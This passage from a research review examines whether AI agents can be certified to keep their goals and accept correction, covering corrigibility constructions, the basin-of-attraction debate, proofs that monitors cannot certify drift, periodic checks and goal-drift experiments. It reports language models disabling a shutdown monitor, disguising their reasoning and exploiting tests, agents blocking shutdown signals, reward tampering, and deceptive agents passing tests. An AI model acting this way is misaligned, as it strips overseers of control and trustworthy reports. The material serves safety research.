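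The agent also performs as well by the original goal as before, until the first update request. This requires that the world respond to the agent's actions and not to its goal. An employer who trusted a corrigible agent more would violate this condition, though probably in the agent's favour.

Under the theorem, sabotage is unattractive only if the agent loses some utility by carrying it out. If the blocking button lay on the direct route, the agent could press it without losing any and would have no reason not to. Hudson therefore advises designing the update channels so that disrupting them always loses the agent at least a little utility. The agent also needs good predictions of what would happen if it refused updates, even though its training rewards it for accepting them.

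In a simple grid world, Hudson trained 64 agents with each of five methods. In one test, a designated signal called for shutdown 90% of the time. Agents with transformed goals accepted shutdown in 92% of runs, and no other method exceeded 10%. In 80% of runs, agents that could not refuse the signal pressed the button that blocked it. Transformed goals had a smaller advantage in a second experiment, in which agents picked fruit. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well there, although it sometimes led agents to ignore nearby fruit and seek out an update.

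Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected cheating. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, this rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat on 92% of tasks, as expected, because the method keeps the original goal. The experiment shows that models can follow a corrigible goal described in a prompt, but it does not show that training would give them one.

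### What the constructions assume about successors

Holtman treats successors as part of the physical world. The agent's possible actions include every command it could send to any sub-agent that might exist, and the agent predicts what those sub-agents will do. With the safety layer, the agent meets the criterion on successors, unlike the designs Soares et al. examined.

Nayebi's agents pass on their corrigibility by definition, because the action that creates a new agent copies all five utilities into it. In the workshop version, the caution utility also penalises any change to the agent's own utilities or weights. If an attacker rewrites them anyway, no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will ever misbehave.

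Hudson extends the transformation by letting the agent refuse updates to its successors as well, and penalising every action that creates an incorrigible agent. The penalty is larger than any possible gain, so the agent never takes such an action. But the theorem assumes that designers have a complete list of these actions. Hudson leaves a general definition to future work and suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

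The copying rule and Hudson's list both become unreliable when an agent helps a company train its replacement. The replacement gets its goal from data and feedback, so it does not inherit any utilities intact. Perhaps nobody will know whether its training belongs on the list until the training has finished.

### What would make errors shrink

None of these results contains a quantity that measures an agent's distance from the reference goal and provably falls after an error has raised it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a loss stays at zero if it starts there. The Gödel machine's score can only improve with each rewrite, but the score is based on a goal that may itself change. Holtman and Hudson remove, at each decision, the incentive to resist a correction, and Nayebi bounds the probability of failure in each round.

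A bound of this last kind could become part of a certificate if something also reduced the drift. People could do this by correcting the agent regularly. Suppose that each round adds 0.01 to the drift D, that a successful correction halves the existing drift, and that the agent resists correction with probability q. The expected drift after one round is then

D × (0.5 + 0.5q) + 0.01.

With q = 0.16, the expected drift falls whenever D is above about 0.024. Over many rounds, the average settles at that level instead of growing, although a run of failed corrections can still push the drift higher for a while. Above 0.024, D is a supermartingale, a property that none of the three constructions provides.

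This requires people to measure the drift well enough to halve it. It also requires q to stay at 0.16 in every round, whatever happened before, so the errors in the agent's learned utilities and planning must stay small as it learns. An agent that has drifted may be more inclined to resist. If q is 0.16 + D, for example, drift below about 0.82 still tends to shrink towards 0.025, but drift that starts above 0.82 tends to grow.

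## The argument that corrigibility attracts

The models in the previous section contain nothing that reduces an agent's errors once they exist. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility* that corrigibility can reduce them. He argued that an agent close enough to corrigible will help people make it more corrigible, and will build successors that are more corrigible still. Christiano calls the set of such agents a broad basin of attraction, meaning a wide range of starting points that all lead to the same outcome. If the argument holds, developers don't have to get an agent's goal exactly right on the first attempt.

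### Why an imperfect agent might improve

Suppose an agent's owners want a room kept at 20 degrees, but a fault in training has given the agent the goal of keeping it at 23. If the agent builds a successor to serve its own goal, it will give the successor the same goal, so the error persists. Now suppose the agent's goal is to provide whatever temperature the owners prefer, and its best estimate of that temperature is 23. It knows the owners would want a successor with a better estimate, so it builds one that asks them. Even if the agent has only a rough idea of people's preferences, it can know that they would like it to be improved.

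Christiano's claim is about act-based agents, which follow an overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that the agent accept correction. Such an agent turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to. Christiano thinks this preference is easy to predict, as is the overseer's preference not to be lied to. The claim does not cover an agent that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with the overseer, because a slight difference in those goals could make the agent and the overseer adversaries.

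The same reasoning applies to a series of increasingly capable agents. Their values may drift a little at each stage, but unless the drift destroys corrigibility, the new agent will try to correct it. Christiano hopes that this makes good behaviour an inductive invariant, a property that carries over from each stage to the next. In Lyapunov's terms, the basin would be a forward invariant set.

Christiano calls the argument "not at all formal" and accepts that some small changes to an agent would still take it out of the basin. If an agent learns to be corrigible, its corrigibility can't protect it against failures of the learning method.

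### Corrigibility as the only goal

In *0. CAST*, the first post of a series, Max Harms (2024) argues that developers should make corrigibility an agent's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an agent whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. The agent does other work, such as medical research, because those people ask it to.

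Harms doubts that corrigibility will emerge from a goal of satisfying people's preferences. Suppose an agent overestimates how much people care about happiness. If it reports the flaw, they can fix it, but the agent expects the fix to make them less happy, so it has a reason to keep quiet. An agent trained to be both ethical and corrigible may have a similar problem, because its imperfect version of ethics can give it a reason to resist correction, whereas an agent whose only goal is corrigibility has no other goal to protect.

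In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a 2025 discussion with the researcher Jeremy Gillen, Harms described how an almost corrigible agent might behave. It might realise that a certain kind of prompt would make it try to seize power. As long as nobody had used that prompt, it would report the weakness and suggest that its makers fix it. Harms contrasted this with an agent designed only to switch itself off. An agent that almost had that goal might be harmless, but it would not help its makers get closer to what they intended.

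Training can also push an agent away from corrigibility, because a more capable agent learns to protect itself from damage and interference, which may make it less willing to accept correction. Suppose each round of correction multiplies an agent's distance from corrigibility by 0.8, and each round of capability training multiplies it by 1.2. One round of each multiplies the distance by 0.96, so it shrinks. If the second factor is 1.3 instead, the product is 1.04, so the distance grows. Harms writes that it is unclear which effect will be stronger in practice, and would prefer that nobody build superintelligent AI for now.

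### The same claim as a Lyapunov argument

A Lyapunov argument that corrigibility attracts requires a distance V that is zero for a fully corrigible agent, a neighbourhood of agents with V below some value c, and a reason why each correction lowers V inside that neighbourhood. The update rule covers the agent, the people who correct it and the training process that carries out their corrections.

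Christiano and Harms give a reason for the agent to want V to fall. But V will fall only if the agent or the people can find the errors and training then changes what they meant it to change.

Neither gives a value for c. Harms expects the agent to recover from small enough errors in nearly every direction, but doesn't know how large the basin is. The earlier example, in which an agent resists correction more as it drifts, had a definite threshold, but nobody has a comparable figure for a real agent.

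Harms proposed a mathematical measure of corrigibility, but later added a note to *0. CAST* that it had failed catastrophically. The measure was one average minus another, which served as a baseline. The first was high if the agent did what a person requested through their actions, even in imagined cases where those actions did not reflect the person's values. The second measured how well things turned out, judged by typical values, when the person's actions did reflect their own values. An agent could therefore raise its score by obeying in the imagined cases and making everything as bad as possible in the normal one. If V were defined using this measure, it would be lowest for a disastrous agent.

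In November 2025, Harms described another difficulty with the idea of distance. Two agents can be almost equally corrigible and still have very different networks. An agent might be close to fully corrigible but need a new architecture and almost completely new training to get the rest of the way. V would be low, but lowering it further would take a large step, which could land the agent outside the basin.

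### Many directions of drift

An agent's goals can drift in many directions. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a basin of attraction requires the agent to recover from drift in every direction, and that each added requirement makes such a basin less likely. If the agent has a 99.9% chance of recovering in each direction and the directions are independent, its chance of recovering in all of them is about 37% for 1,000 directions and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000.

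Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that a single argument can establish any number of claims. One proof that 1 + 1 = 2 also shows that the sum is not 3, 4 or any other number. Likewise, an agent that notices when it is becoming less corrigible and repairs itself could do so whichever way it drifts. If there is a 50% chance that this mechanism works in every direction, the chance of a basin is at least 50%, however many directions there are. Shah added that one can't treat an intelligent agent's choices as random changes. For example, most glasses in people's homes are intact, even though most ways of handling a glass would break it.

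One participant in the discussion distinguished staying corrigible from becoming corrigible. An agent that is already corrigible might reliably notice and correct its errors. The claim that an imperfectly corrigible agent will help complete its corrigibility is stronger, since some nearby versions may not repair themselves.

Byrnes doubted that a corrigible agent would stay corrigible. The mechanism meant to correct the agent is part of the agent, so learning can change it too. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent learns how much its supervisor cares about a friend and gradually comes to care about the friend too. It then decides to obey the supervisor unless the supervisor tries to hurt the friend. That may never happen, so the agent might obey in more than 99.9% of cases, but it would resist any attempt to remove the exception. V therefore can't simply be the share of instructions that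 the agent disobeys.

Shah answered that such drift threatens any goal, and that more intelligent agents should be better at preventing it. Byrnes replied that an agent might become dangerous before it became intelligent enough to keep its goals stable. Neither had evidence about which would come first.

Shah's reply refutes the calculation with independent directions, but only for drift that leaves the correcting mechanism intact, so the number of directions matters less than whether ordinary learning is likely to damage that mechanism. Byrnes accepted that an agent would become and stay corrigible if developers could measure corrigibility perfectly and trained the agent to score higher on that measure. V would then be the training loss. But a corrigible agent and a deceptive one can take the same actions for different reasons, so a measure based only on actions would not distinguish them.

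### Whether the overseer's values attract too

Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, applies the argument to the overseer. Overseers may have absorbed a mistaken ideology, prefer advisers who agree with them, or take careless risks with new technology. A corrigible agent would learn what such an overseer wants, so V could reach zero while the overseer's mistakes remained.

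Dai argues that we can conclude the result is safe only if we assume a second basin, around the values the overseer ought to have. But if this basin existed, it would also help agents trained directly on human values, so corrigibility would lose some of its advantage over that approach. Dai asks whether such a basin exists and how anyone could find out.

One commenter guessed that if people are careful enough, both basins are wide in some directions and narrow in others. Suppose a basin extends 1 unit from the target in one direction and 0.01 in another, and that training errors in each direction follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors almost never leave the basin in the wide direction, but they leave it about 92% of the time in the narrow one, so we can't learn much from the basin's average width. Harms hopes that most training errors will fall in directions where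 the basin around corrigibility is wide.

Dai was not reassured, and estimated that at most three people were working full-time on the philosophical questions that such care would require. A certificate of goal preservation would not help, because it takes the reference goal as given.

### Flaws that tests do not reveal

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, accepts that corrigibility is a good target but expects correction to stop working too early. Developers test an agent, fix the flaws they find and test again. This removes the flaws that tests can reveal, but the others have no effect until conditions change, so developers see nothing to correct.

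Gillen compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builders can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks, but to prepare for the storm they need a theory of how waves and rust affect each part. For an AI agent, the comparable change comes after it has run several large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives.

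For example, an agent might behave well because it imagines what an overseer would approve of, but do so only while it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. It would pass every test during that time, then stop consulting the imagined overseer once it thought it knew more. Developers can also hide a flaw while trying to fix it, because training against examples of bad behaviour may remove the behaviour but leave its cause.

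A simple model shows how this affects a Lyapunov argument. Suppose V is the sum of a visible part, which tests can measure, and a hidden part. The visible part starts at 1 and halves with each round of correction. The hidden part starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.01 per round.

| Round | Visible part | Hidden part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.13 | 0.255 |
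| 6 | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.176 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.17 | 0.178 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The measured quantity falls in every round, but the total falls for six rounds and then rises, because the seventh correction removes only 0.008 while the hidden part grows by 0.01. By round 100, the agent is as far from corrigible as it was at the start, although its test results are the best they have been. Even if correction were more effective and removed 90% of the visible part each round, the total would start to rise in round 3, after reaching a lower minimum of 0.13.

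Corrections can also add to the hidden part. If a tenth of each apparent improvement only conceals a flaw, the hidden part ends up 0.1 higher than in the table. If all of each improvement only conceals flaws, corrections never lower the total.

The outcome changes if the agent or its developers discover hidden flaws. Suppose they find a tenth of the hidden part each round, which then counts as visible and gets corrected along with the rest. The hidden part starts at 0.1 and stays there, because it loses 0.01 and gains 0.01 each round. The visible part approaches 0.01, so the total settles at 0.11 instead of growing. Christiano and Harms expect a nearly corrigible agent to help find hidden flaws, while Gillen expects that too few will be found.

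### Replies to Gillen

Seth Herd, a researcher who had been more optimistic about the basin, agreed with Gillen in the comments that "there really isn't much of a basin". Herd expected an AI of roughly human ability to give real help while it believed that it shared its makers' goals, but to turn against its makers once it realised that it didn't. He still thought that fairly small changes to current methods might be enough.

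Another commenter asked why there could be no middle ground, in which an agent starts to meet new conditions, notices that something is going wrong and reports it. Gillen conceded that this could happen, for instance if an agent's view of how much its overseer knows changed gradually and the agent reported the change. But Gillen expected most such changes to be fast, since an agent that realises a habit works against its goals may drop the habit at once. The commenter pointed out that people often take years to change a habit and usually lose their religion in stages. Gillen accepted that religion was a decent analogy and that overseers might sometimes catch such a change in time, but expected an AI that could modify itself to change faster than people.

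The same commenter asked whether Gillen was assuming that the agent had no underlying corrigible motive. Gillen answered that this was closer to a conclusion than an assumption, because many different motives would produce the same behaviour in tests. Developers are therefore unlikely to get exactly the right motive at the start, and they can't use corrections to distinguish between the motives that remain.

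A further objection was that a more capable agent can do more of the correcting itself, so correction can continue beyond the limits of human ability. On this view, the basin exists as long as the agent and the people together remove errors faster than they introduce them. Gillen replied that the agent will fix only what it regards as errors. The dangerous errors are differences in its goals that it would still endorse after thinking about them, and a more capable agent has no more reason to remove those.

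Gillen agrees that better tools for inspecting networks would help and that fixing each flaw improves the odds a little, but thinks the benefit soon levels off. Gillen considers it nearly certain that, on the current path, corrigibility will not survive the change in conditions. That estimate comes from listing ways an imagined agent could pass its tests and fail later, and Gillen acknowledges that such a list can overstate the danger by including implausible flaws. The argument gives a good reason not to rely on test results, but it doesn't establish how quickly hidden flaws grow or how many are discovered.

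Harms had already accepted much of this in November 2025, after conversations with Gillen. The notes added to *0. CAST* list the basin metaphor among the proposal's serious flaws. Harms now expects that, without a much better theory of how an agent's mind works, developers will run out of visible flaws to fix long before they have an agent that stays corrigible when conditions change, but still considers corrigibility the best target. A later comment on the post defends a weaker, less reliable version of the basin and describes the loss of feedback as a problem with current training methods rather than with the target.

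### What evidence would support a basin

Harms has suggested a way to test whether corrigibility is a single idea. Researchers would describe situations to many people, or to AI systems, and ask what a perfectly corrigible agent would do. If the answers differed widely, there might be no single distance for V to measure.

Researchers could test the mechanism by planting flaws in two groups of agents, one with corrigibility as its only goal and one with some other goal. If Christiano and Harms are right, the first group should report flaws that nobody asked about and suggest changes that would make the agents easier to correct, and should do so more often than the second group.

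To measure the basin, developers could push copies of an agent away from corrigibility, by different amounts and in different directions, and then resume normal correction. The people correcting the copies should not know what had changed. If the copies recovered from small pushes in a given direction but not from large ones, the largest push they recovered from would be an estimate of c in that direction. Random pushes would probably miss the directions in which the basin is narrow, so some testers should search for pushes that prevent recovery.

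Developers can retrain a model that does nothing to help, so recovery alone would not support the basin argument. In the debate with Gillen, Harms described current models as correctable because they are weak, which is different from being corrigible. The experiment would therefore need a comparison in which people correct the agent without its help. The basin argument predicts that when the agent helps, errors shrink faster or larger errors can be corrected.

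Developers would then have to repeat the measurement under changed conditions, such as after the agent had become more capable, worked for months without supervision or redesigned part of itself. They should use tests that played no part in the corrections, since the visible part in the table falls whether or not there is a basin. A commenter on Gillen's post pointed out that shipbuilders don't have to wait ten years to study rust, because warm seawater can corrode a sample bolt as much in about a month. AI developers could similarly give an agent years' worth of experience in a closed environment before releasing it. It is harder to safely reproduce the condition in which the agent really could prevent its own correction.

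## Proofs of what cannot be certified

Tests of a corrigibility basin can fail because developers chose the wrong tests. Other obstacles are proven, so better testing cannot remove them. Under the strictest, even a monitor with unlimited computing power would fail if it could read only the agent's own record.

### Two runs with the same record

Li and colleagues consider a monitor that reads every input, internal state, output and log available to the agent. The monitor must correctly label every run that could occur in the deployment as "drift" or "no drift".

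Suppose two possible runs leave exactly the same record, but the agent has drifted in only one of them. The monitor's verdict depends only on the record, so it is the same for both runs and wrong for one. This proof covers every kind of agent, and adding more monitors that use the same record doesn't help. Random verdicts don't help either. A monitor that gives the verdict "no drift" for this record 70% of the time is right 70% of the time if the agent hasn't drifted and 30% of the time if it has.

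The proof also applies to a Lyapunov function calculated from the record. The function would have to be zero in one run and positive in the other, but it has the same value in both.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bibliography. An entry with authors, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so a reader can't tell without searching the literature. In another of their examples, a coding agent has to update service A, which it reaches through an alias (a name that the network translates into an address). If the alias secretly leads to service B, the agent updates the wrong service, although its program, its inputs and every response it receives are the same as if the alias led to A.

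Even a perfect reading of the agent's network would not reveal the wrong service, because the difference lies outside the agent. A monitor with only part of the record can confuse more cases, such as an honest agent and a deceptive one that write the same replies. Better tools for inspecting networks might tell those two agents apart.

The theorem doesn't show that such pairs of runs exist in any particular deployment. Li and colleagues say developers must establish that case by case. An authenticated identity for the service would remove the pair in the alias example. In general, extra information is enough for a correct verdict exactly when no two runs that need different verdicts share both the record and the extra information. The theorem rules out only perfect certification. A detector that is right on 99% of runs may still exist, but developers need outside information to find out that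 it is that accurate.

### Agents that run an unpredictable program

A monitor that could observe both the agent and the world might still be unable to predict what the agent will do. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. If such an algorithm existed, one could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

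Li and colleagues use the halting problem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will keep its goal forever. For any program, they construct an agent that starts with the right goal and runs the program in the background, one instruction at a time. If the program halts, the agent switches permanently to another goal. The agent therefore keeps its goal forever exactly when the program never halts, so an algorithm that could decide for every agent whether it keeps its goal forever would also solve the halting problem.

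Nayebi proves the same for corrigibility, using an agent that does nothing unless the program halts, in which case it takes one forbidden action. No general procedure can therefore vet Nayebi's own agents once an attacker has overwritten their utilities. The problem remains undecidable even when overseers use methods such as debate between AI systems, if the agents can use the same method.

Running an agent for long enough can confirm that it drifts, provided that the drift is visible when it happens, but it can never confirm that the agent will not drift. Suppose that every agent that keeps its goal had a certificate, and that a program could check certificates without ever accepting a false one. Running any agent while trying every possible certificate in turn would then eventually reveal either drift or a valid certificate, which would settle whether the agent keeps its goal. Li and colleagues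 have proved that no procedure can settle this for every agent. So for any checker that never accepts a false certificate, there are agents that keep their goal forever but have no certificate that it would accept.

A suitable function still exists for these agents. Let V be 1 if the agent will ever have the wrong goal, starting from its present state, and 0 otherwise. V never rises, and if it starts at 0 the agent keeps its goal forever. But computing V for every such agent would mean solving the halting problem.

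### Choosing agents that people can check

Designers need a method that works for the agent they build, not for every agent, and they can choose an agent simple enough to verify. They could also refuse to run any agent without a proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents apply this rule to their successors, but Löb's theorem then limits which successors an agent can approve.

The halting argument also assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A closed, deterministic system with finite memory must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so one could in principle run it until it repeats and look for drift. However, even 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, so this could take far too long in practice.

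Nayebi lists restricting the class of agents as one way around the problem, but considers it unlikely that people would accept the restriction. That is a prediction about developers, not a mathematical limit. Restricting agents is also technically difficult, because an agent that can write and run any code can run the program in Li and colleagues' construction. A restriction would therefore have to cover the code the agent runs and the successors it builds.

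Another option is to check the agent over a limited period. If the agent and its environment are deterministic, an auditor can check any fixed number of steps by simulation. For agents that behave randomly, Nayebi has the auditor simulate H steps repeatedly and estimate how often the agent violates corrigibility. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nayebi has in mind horizons of thousands of tokens, the length used in current safety tests.

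The proof supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem states. According to the theorem, the audit can determine whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. But the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated probability is below a quarter, so an agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs would usually pass. Auditors can lower the threshold, but sampling can't establish that a probability is zero. To be 95% confident that the probability is below one in a million, they would need about three million runs without a violation.

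An agent that changes its goal at step H + 1 passes every audit of H steps. Auditors can repeat the audit from the agent's current state before each H-step period ends, for as long as the agent is in use.

### Stable systems whose certificates are hard to find

In control theory, converse Lyapunov theorems guarantee that stable systems have Lyapunov functions, but not that anyone can find them. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, traces the standard construction to the mathematician José Massera. Like Bof and colleagues' version, Massera's construction adds up the system's distances from the target, but it does so over the whole future.

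For the rule x′ = 0.8x, the sum of the squared distances is x² + 0.64x² + 0.41x² + …, or about 2.78x². The sum falls at every step because each step removes its first term. A formula gives the sum here, but most systems have no such formula. Kellett compares these theorems to Claude Shannon's theorem on noisy communication channels, which proves that good codes exist but doesn't supply one. Linear systems are an exception, since solving a set of linear equations gives V.

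For systems described by polynomials, a computer can search for a polynomial V. The usual method makes the search efficient by requiring both V and the rate at which V falls to be sums of squares. The search can fail even when the system is stable. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) presents a stable system with only two variables and terms of degree at most two that has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

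They also prove that deciding stability is strongly NP-hard for systems of degree three, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. The proof turns a type of logic puzzle known to be hard into a landscape whose height is zero at the target and at any solution of the puzzle, and positive everywhere else. The system always moves downhill, and if the puzzle has a solution, it can get stuck there. The system is therefore stable exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

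In 1976 Vladimir Arnold asked whether any algorithm could decide the stability of polynomial systems, and he later conjectured that none could. Korda (2026) used AI systems to prove the conjecture in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*. The proof turns any program into a polynomial system that simulates it. The simulation runs the program for a limited number of steps, then restarts it with a limit one step higher, and each restart pushes the state further from the target. If the program halts, the number of restarts is bounded wherever the system starts, so the target is stable. If the program never halts, the restarts continue forever and the target is unstable.

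A month later, *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) proved a similar result for a stronger kind of stability, in which the system also approaches the target from every starting point. For homogeneous systems, whose terms all have the same degree, the problem is undecidable for every odd degree from three upwards, given enough variables. The proof checker Lean has verified the main theorems of both papers.

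Every stable system of the kind that Shevchenko and colleagues study has a certificate, a polynomial that satisfies two inequalities. An algorithm can search for such a polynomial one degree at a time, and the search halts exactly when the system is stable. If it has run for a year without success, the system may be unstable or the certificate may have a higher degree. No computable formula can bound the degree in advance, because the search could then stop at that bound and stability would be decidable, which it is not. By contrast, some agents that keep their goals have no certificate that a given checker would accept.

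Undecidability doesn't prevent people from finding Lyapunov functions for particular systems. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained transformers on examples generated from random solutions. The transformers did better than existing algorithms and humans on polynomial systems, and also found new functions for non-polynomial systems. A similar search for a certificate of an agent's goals would first need an exact description of how the agent learns and a definition of drift, and the lack of these is currently a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

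### When the quantity that falls is knowledge of human values

Agents that learn only from one another get no new information about what people want. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of such agents can't keep learning, stay isolated and remain safe all at once.

Their argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The agents are isolated if their next state depends on human values only through their present state. In that case, the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, implies that the information their state contains about those values never increases, like a Lyapunov function. But the agents' owners want to keep this information, and the theorem sets only an upper limit on it.

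Suppose people have one of two equally likely sets of values, and the agents start with one bit that records which. If each generation copies the bit with a 1% chance of error, the information about people's values falls to 0.92 bits after one generation, 0.56 after ten and 0.01 after a hundred. If the copying is perfect, the information stays at 1 bit. The inequality allows both cases, so it can't prove Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the information "inevitably decays".

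Wang and colleagues need further assumptions to prove a decline. In each round, the agents generate a limited number of samples and train on them. A type of safe response with a probability of 0.001 will be missing from 1,000 samples about 37% of the time. They assume that if this response and everything similar to it are missing, training lowers its probability on average, apart from an error term whose size they don't specify. If that term is large enough, no decline follows. Their theorem also applies only once some safe responses have become this rare.

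Part of the conclusion holds without the assumption if the agents copy the frequencies in their samples. A response missing from one sample then gets probability zero and never returns. But rare harmful responses disappear in the same way, so the agents don't necessarily become less safe. A neural network may behave differently, because training on some responses can make related ones more likely.

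Knowing people's values is also different from acting on them. An agent that knows what people want and does the opposite has lost no information. One that applies this knowledge carelessly could improve by reflecting on it, without new input. The inequality limits what isolated agents can know about human values, and this limit matters most when they meet a question that their original training didn't settle.

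In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents built on the language model Qwen3-8B learned in isolation for 20 rounds. In agents trained with reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of replies to attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and accuracy on a truthfulness test fell. Agents that learned through a memory also got worse on both measures. No comparison group received outside feedback, so the experiments don't show how much of the decline came from isolation.

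The paper proposes several remedies. Having people review the agents' data or occasionally adding real-world data brings in new information. Restoring a saved version recovers information that later versions have lost. Making the agents' outputs more random or deleting old memories brings in no information about human values, though it may help in other ways.

### Turning a goal into a number

Even with outside information and an agent simple enough to analyse, developers still have to choose a number that represents drift, and there is no agreed measure of distance between goals. Li and colleagues don't specify their distance measure and use only whether the distance is zero. That is enough for their impossibility proofs, but it can't show an agent getting gradually closer to its goal.

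Suppose agent A acts against the reference goal in one situation in 1,000, causing a loss of 100 each time, and agent B does so in half of all situations, causing a loss of 1 each time. A is closer to the goal on average, with a loss of 0.1 per situation to B's 0.5, but B is closer in the worst case. An update that turned B into A would reduce drift measured by the average and increase drift measured by the worst case. The best available fix is to define drift as the loss people suffer, judged by the reference goal, over a stated set of situations. Developers should choose the situations, and decide between the average and the worst case, before they see the results. The measure still can't cover situations that nobody thought to include.

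An agent's concepts may also change as it learns. An agent that protects patients' records might at first count only people admitted to a hospital as patients, and later include users of an online clinic. Its instruction is the same, but the goal it acts on has changed, perhaps for the better. Comparing the agent's old and new internal representations would not show whether this change is drift. People can define the concept outside the agent by labelling examples, adding new ones as circumstances change, and checking the agent's judgements against them.

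The examples have to cover the new circumstances. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which agents kept their navigation skills in a new environment but pursued something that had only accompanied the reward during training. Labels from the old environment would not have revealed the difference.

Third, a score may stop measuring drift once something optimises it. Nayebi proves an extreme case where an agent can replace all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. If genuine rewards are at most 1, the constant is 2.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, tampering yields a total discounted reward of 21, while working without tampering yields at most 10. An agent that maximises the rewards it will receive therefore always tampers. Nayebi's separate utilities are meant to avoid this, but developers have to learn them from data, so the risk then depends on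 how good their evaluations are.

Developers can make a score unreliable even if the agent never tampers with it. Suppose a test passes every sound version of an agent and 1% of the versions that have drifted. If half of all candidates have drifted, about 1% of those that pass have drifted too. If 99% of candidates have drifted and the developers keep trying until one passes, that version has about a 50% chance of having drifted. The usual remedy is to keep some tests out of both training and selection, and to store the results where the agent can't change them. Such a test becomes less independent each time developers use it to choose between versions, so they need a supply of new ones.

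Finally, a legitimate revision of the goal can change the agent's behaviour in exactly the same way as drift. The remedy that follows from Li and colleagues' definitions is to keep an authenticated record of each authorised goal outside the agent and measure drift from the latest one. This fails if the agent persuades its owners to adopt the goal it has already drifted to, because the measured drift then falls to zero. Owners can reduce the risk by getting advice from sources the agent doesn't control. Li and colleagues leave society to judge whether the owners' goal is legitimate.

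### Checks at regular intervals

Because nobody can certify all of an agent's future behavior in advance, Li and colleagues propose outside checks while the agent works. They divide the work into units, such as one cycle of a coding agent editing a program, testing it and trying again. If each unit is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then L units in a row are all correct with probability at least pᴸ. This holds even if the units aren't independent.

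Developers choose a target τ for this probability. The longest allowed stretch between checks is then ln τ / ln p, rounded down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, this is 13 units, because 0.95¹³ is about 0.513 and 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.488. Raising p to 0.99 with τ still at 0.5 would allow 68 units. Raising τ to 0.9 with p at 0.95 would allow only 2.

Suppose each check finds and corrects an existing error with probability at least q, and never spoils correct work. The probability that at least one of k checks leaves an error in place is then at most

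1 − [pᴸ + (1 − pᴸ)q]ᵏ.

For 100 units of work with a check every 13, there are 8 checks. If q is 0.99, the cumulative risk is at most 3.8%. The table compares this with other intervals.

| Units between checks | Number of checks | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.9% |
| 13 | 8 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% |

Li and colleagues warn that the bounds can't rank different schedules. The bounds seem to favour checking rarely, but they apply to different events. With several checks, an error that gets past one counts even if a later check corrects it, whereas with a single check at the end, only errors that get past that check count. The formula also assumes that a check works equally well after 100 units as after one, although errors may be harder to find and undo once other work depends on them. Li and colleagues also recommend a check before any serious action that people can't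 reverse.

The cumulative risk still grows with the length of the task. With a check every 13 units, the bound is 31% for 1,000 units and 98% for 10,000. Regular checks therefore don't provide the permanent guarantee that a Lyapunov function would, unless they become more reliable as the work goes on.

The reliability of the checks is also uncertain. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Reviewers sometimes miss errors. They also sometimes change correct answers into wrong ones, which the formula assumes never happens. The values of p and q must also hold whatever the agent has learned since the last check. If it has learned to hide its errors and q falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the bound for 100 units rises from 3.8% to 33%.

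## Measurements of goal drift in language model agents

How well regular checks work depends on how often an agent goes wrong between them and whether it recovers. No theorem gives these values, but since 2025 researchers have tried to measure them in language model agents. A certificate needs a quantity that tracks the agent's goal and comes back down after something raises it.

### A trading agent under pressure

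Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage the investments of a fictional firm. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt (the owner's standing instructions), was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which represented one quarter, the agent saw new prices and bought or sold shares. The two goals required different shares, so the trades showed which goal the agent was following.

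For 30 steps, the agent received emails from unhappy investors and news about successful rivals that gave it reasons to pursue the other goal, but it was never ordered to switch. The researchers ran 20 random variations of each test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024.

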